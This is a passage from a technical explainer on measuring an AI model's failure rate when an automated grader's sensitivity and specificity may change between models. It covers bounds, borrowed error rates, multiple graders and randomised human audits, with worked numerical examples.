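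### Labels for every kind

Correcting by kind of output requires a calibration set with both failures and acceptable outputs of every kind the new model produces. Failures are harder to collect. In the example, a random sample of 500 outputs from the old model would contain about 20 failures among short outputs and only 5 among long ones. The grader must also do better than chance on each kind, because at chance the formula divides by zero.

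Dividing outputs into finer kinds makes the assumption of constant error rates more plausible but leaves fewer labels for each kind. Ameur and colleagues tested this with 48 kinds, made from four lengths, four families of task and three levels of tool use. They counted a kind as covered if the calibration set had at least five labels of each class for it, and used the overall error rates for kinds that weren't covered. The last column shows the error when people instead labelled a random 12% of the outputs under test.

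| Calibration labels | Share of outputs in covered kinds | Average error, correction by kind | Average error, 12% random labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points | about 2 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points | about 2 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points | about 2 points |
| 4,800 | 81% | 7.7 points | about 2 points |

The table doesn't compare equal numbers of labels, because the paper leaves out how many outputs were under test.

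In their benchmark of four agents, where coverage was not a problem, correcting with a single pair of error rates left biases of up to 24.5 points. Using the exact error rates for each kind of output reduced the average error from 16.8 points to 1.8 and raised the share of intervals that contained the truth from 1.6% to 94%.

Ameur and colleagues describe both tests as semi-synthetic and call for tests on real agents with live graders. They assume constant error rates within each kind of output, so their tests can't show how often real graders meet that condition.

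### A range for outputs without error rates

If the calibration set has no labels for one kind of output, a developer can correct the failure rates for the other kinds and assume nothing about this one. Its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the range for the model's overall failure rate is as wide as that kind's share of outputs. The grader's flags on those outputs don't narrow the range, because when the grader's error rates are unknown, any failure rate could have produced the same flags.

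In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a fifth of the outputs have no usable error rates. Converted to failure rates, the bounds are 35.5% and 55.5%, and the true rate is 47.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs gives 56.9%, which is above the upper bound.

This works badly when failures are rare. If the developer in the running example had no labels for long outputs, the range would be 1% to 51%. If the developer had outside reason to believe that at most a tenth of long outputs fail, the range would narrow to 1% to 6%, but the upper end would then depend almost entirely on that belief.

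### A range from limits on the error rates

A developer may be unable to say what Se and Sp are on the new model but willing to say how low they could be. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive the range that follows from lower limits alone. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ p/a

with the lower end replaced by zero if it is negative. The upper end holds because flagged failures make up at least a·π of all outputs and can't outnumber the flags. For the lower end, the grader can wrongly flag at most 1 − b of the acceptable outputs, so any flags beyond that must be real failures. For a yes-or-no grader the range can't be made narrower without further assumptions, since every rate within it fits both the flags and the limits.

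With no limits on the grader's errors, its flags carry no information about the failure rate, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that any interval that contains the true rate 95% of the time, whatever the grader's errors, must stretch from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

Upper limits on Se and Sp narrow the range further. Take the new model on which the grader flags 3.46% of outputs, and suppose the developer believes that Se is between 0.60 and 0.95 and Sp between 0.97 and 0.99. The corrected rate is lowest when sensitivity is high and specificity is low:

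(0.0346 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0046/0.92 = 0.5%

It is highest in the opposite case:

(0.0346 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0246/0.59 = 4.2%

The true rate lies between 0.5% and 4.2%, if the limits are right. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity. With Sp fixed at 0.98, the full range of sensitivities gives rates from 1.6% to 2.5%. With Se fixed at 0.75, the two-point range of specificities gives rates from 0.6% to 3.3%.

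With 10,000 graded outputs, sampling error widens the range to between 0.1% and 4.8%. That is a wide range, but all of it is below the old model's 5%, so the developer could claim an improvement if the 5% is known accurately.

The developer can also calculate how wrong the limits would have to be to overturn that claim. Ignoring sampling error, the new model would fail 5% of the time if the grader's specificity were 0.99 and its sensitivity 0.50. A reader who finds such a low sensitivity plausible should not accept the claim. This may be the most useful way to present the calculation, because readers don't have to agree on the limits first.

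Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, took a similar approach to early Covid-19 data, treating test accuracy as unknown and possibly variable. The resulting bounds contradicted some of the bolder speculation about how far the virus had spread.

Limits on sensitivity and specificity can be linked, which may narrow the range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) shows that ignoring such a link gives needlessly wide bounds on prevalence. In the case it studies, the data restrict sensitivity and specificity to a line, so some combinations are impossible. A developer can't assume a helpful link, though. The highest rate in the example comes from low sensitivity combined with high specificity, and a grader would show this combination if the new model's outputs all looked a little better.

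Choosing the limits is the hardest part. Error rates on several earlier models are a natural guide, but they may vary widely. In the coding study, one grader's sensitivity ranged from 0.05 to 0.93 across 35 agents. A flagged rate below 1% would show that the upper limit on specificity is too low, but most wrong limits can't be detected this way.

Ranges also limit what a developer can say about which model is better. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose rates were known only as ranges. When they ranked one agent above another only if the two ranges didn't overlap, the reported ranks were consistent with the truth in all 1,000 runs. Rankings based on the midpoints of the ranges were never entirely correct.

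### Shifting borrowed error rates up and down

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they take a test's error rates from another study. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues, 2026) studied HIV patients in East Africa who stopped coming to clinics. Many had died, but the records showed only a gap in care. In one programme, field workers traced 4,238 of these patients and found that 27% were dead. The researchers used this to estimate how often a death goes unrecorded, then applied the estimate to a second programme with 3,886 patients.

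To test the borrowed error rates, they shifted the log-odds that a death goes unrecorded by amounts from −0.5 to 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.61 to 1.65. The estimated effects of age, sex and immune status remained fairly stable, but the predicted risks of death and of leaving care were somewhat sensitive to the shift. A failure rate is more like a predicted risk than an effect, so it is probably sensitive to such shifts too.

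A developer can do the same with Se and Sp. Shifting the log-odds of each by up to 0.5 in either direction gives a sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.94 and a specificity between 0.967 and 0.988. If the grader flags 3.46% of outputs, the corrected rate is then between 0.2% and 2.7%.

Real graders' error rates have shifted by much more than 0.5. On the biology exam questions, one grader's rate of false flags rose from 1.2% on the first model to 25.4% on the second, a shift of 3.3. A developer whose sensitivity analysis stopped at 0.5 would have trusted a correction that was off by 52 percentage points.

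### Limits inside the estimate

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the error rates for a different purpose, to make a single estimate more precise. It fits the failure rate and both error rates by maximum likelihood, keeping the error rates within those limits. The fit uses a small set of outputs that people have labelled and a much larger set that only the grader has judged.

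The limits come from the human labels, and more labels make them tighter. If people found 10 failures and the grader had flagged 8 of them, the method restricts sensitivity to between about 0.60 and 0.88. This is a 75% credible interval, meaning sensitivity has a 75% probability of lying inside it if every value was equally likely beforehand.

The method was tested on a classifier of toxic comments and on the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an older chat model. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that also split the outputs by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and by just over 30% on the answers. The gains were largest with few labels.

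These results don't support borrowing error rates from another model, because the labels and the verdicts both came from the model under test. Limits taken from an old model could badly distort the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove that setting the error rates to wrong values leaves a bias that more data can't remove.

Suppose a developer has labels for 500 random outputs from a new model that fails 2% of the time, and 10,000 more outputs with only the grader's verdicts. The grader's specificity has fallen to 0.97, but the developer holds it at the old 0.98. I calculate from their likelihood function that the estimated failure rate would be about 3.0%, almost as bad as the 3.1% from the transported correction.

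 The 500 labels alone would have been right on average.

### Several graders instead of labels

Three graders can in theory reveal the failure rate without any human labels. If their mistakes are independent of one another, they agree more often than chance only because some outputs really are failures. The covariance between the verdicts of graders 1 and 2 is then π(1 − π)·J₁·J₂, and likewise for the other pairs. The corresponding three-way term is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)·J₁·J₂·J₃. Squaring the three-way term and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves

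(1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)]

This is 47 for a failure rate of 2% and 22 for 4%, so the verdicts alone would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

Language models rarely make independent mistakes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer drop the assumption of independence because models share training data, benchmarks and methods. In the second-hand analysis of AgentRewardBench, the graders' errors remained clearly dependent even among runs of similar length with the same outcome.

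Ameur and colleagues found in simulations that the average error of the three-grader method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence between graders grew. With human labels on a random 10% of outputs, it stayed at or below 1 point. A developer can allow for some dependence and report a range, but deciding how much to allow for requires human labels or some other outside source, because it can't be determined from the verdicts.

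### A random audit of the new model

In a randomised audit, the developer draws outputs from the model under test at random with known probabilities, and people label them. The simplest estimate of the failure rate is the share of labelled outputs marked as failures. With 1,000 labels and a true failure rate of 2%, its standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. A typical 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

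The grader's verdicts can make this more precise. Ameur and colleagues use an estimator called augmented inverse-probability weighting. It starts with a prediction m for every output, which is the probability of failure given the grader's verdict and the kind of output. For each output that people have labelled, it then adds a correction:

estimate = average of [m + (R/φ)·(Y − m)]

Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output. R is 1 if people labelled the output and 0 if they didn't. φ is the probability that the audit would select the output.

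Suppose the grader missed a failure, giving it a prediction of m = 0.002, and the audit has a one-in-ten chance of selecting it. If selected, the failure contributes 0.002 + 10 × 0.998, or 9.982. Otherwise it contributes 0.002. The average is 0.1 × 9.982 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 1. An acceptable output with the same prediction and chance of selection contributes −0.018 if selected and 0.002 otherwise, which average to 0. The prediction cancels out of both averages, so a bad grader makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

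Chen, Lu and colleagues extend their efficient estimator to graders whose error rates vary from item to item, and they give the same formula for this case.

The guarantee holds only if every output has some chance of selection and the developer knows that chance. The prediction for an output must not use that output's own label, so developers fit predictions on one part of the data and apply them to another.

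In the four-agent benchmark, audits kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. These tests are semi-synthetic too, but that matters less here because random selection prevents bias regardless of how the grader behaves.

### Which outputs to read

An audit can select some outputs with higher probability than others. The best rule is to make each output's probability of selection proportional to √[m(1 − m)], where m is its predicted probability of failure. This quantity is largest when the prediction is most uncertain. For the new model in the running example, 47.9% of flagged outputs and 0.2% of unflagged ones are failures, so the audit should be about 11 times as likely to select a flagged output as an unflagged one. With 1,000 labels for 10,000 outputs, people would read about 300 of the 376 flagged outputs and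 700 of the 9,624 unflagged ones.

| Use of 1,000 labels | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| Random labels alone | 0.44 points |
| Random labels with the grader's verdicts | 0.35 points |
| 300 flagged and 700 unflagged outputs, with verdicts | 0.22 points |

Matching the last row with random labels alone would take a sample of about 4,100. The gain depends on failures being rare and the grader being good. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, equal probabilities gave a variance only 8% above the lowest possible.

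The figure of 0.22 points is also somewhat optimistic. The grader misses 20 failures in this example, and people auditing 700 unflagged outputs would find one or two of them on average, each standing for about 14 failures. In roughly a quarter of audits they would find none, and the developer would then report too low a rate with too narrow an interval.

The same audit is much better at detecting a grader that has become worse. In the earlier case, the new model really fails 4% of the time, but sensitivity has fallen to 0.46, so the transported correction still gives 2%. The grader now misses 216 failures. People reading 700 unflagged outputs would find about 16 of them, so the developer would almost certainly notice the problem.

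### Repeated looks and related tasks

A developer may check the results after each batch of labels and stop as soon as they look decisive. Ordinary 95% intervals don't account for this repeated checking. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits that checked the interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to contain the true rate at every check, did so in 99.5%. It is valid only while the model stays the same, so a developer can't continue the same sequence after an update.

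Related tasks can also make an audit look more precise than it is. In another simulation, eight systems were equally good, and the tasks came in groups of ten, with each group taken from one software repository. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false claim of a difference in 19% of runs. Allowing for the groups reduced this to 3.5%. Safety tests often use many variants of one scenario and may need the same adjustment.

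### What the labels cost

Reading and labelling 1,000 outputs at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and transcripts of long agent runs could take much longer. Lù and colleagues describe human evaluation of web agents as substantially slower and more expensive than automatic grading. Even so, developers can check error rates more easily than many epidemiologists can, because they already have every output of the new model on file. Balanos and colleagues borrowed error rates because checking them directly would have meant tracing patients in their communities.

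Reusing old labels can also give a less precise estimate than labelling the same number of new outputs. Suppose a developer corrects by kind in the example of short and long outputs, using 400 acceptable outputs of each kind from the old model. Uncertainty about specificity alone gives the new model's corrected rate a standard error of 0.95 points. If people labelled 800 random outputs of the new model instead, the standard error would be 0.49 points. The old labels save work only if the developer reuses them for several updates, and the grader's error rates may change with each update.

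Bounding the failure rate with assumed limits on Se and Sp requires no new labels, but it may save little work. In the worked example, the assumed limits gave a range from 0.5% to 4.2%. If people labelled 300 random outputs from the new model and found 6 failures, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The labelling would take 25 hours at five minutes per output, and the interval would be based on evidence about the new model rather than assumed limits.

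Audits need many labels when failures are very rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, more than a third of audits with 1,000 random labels would find no failures. The developer could then say only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Reading more of the flagged outputs helps if the grader catches most failures, but the audit will usually miss any very rare failure that the grader misses.

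Human readers make mistakes too, and random selection doesn't correct them. When a second expert labelled some of the runs in AgentRewardBench, the two experts agreed on whether a run had succeeded 89.3% of the time. Disagreement should be less common when nearly all outputs are plainly acceptable, but small error rates matter more when failures are rare. If readers wrongly call 1% of acceptable outputs failures, an audit of a model that fails 2% of the time will give a failure rate of about 3%.
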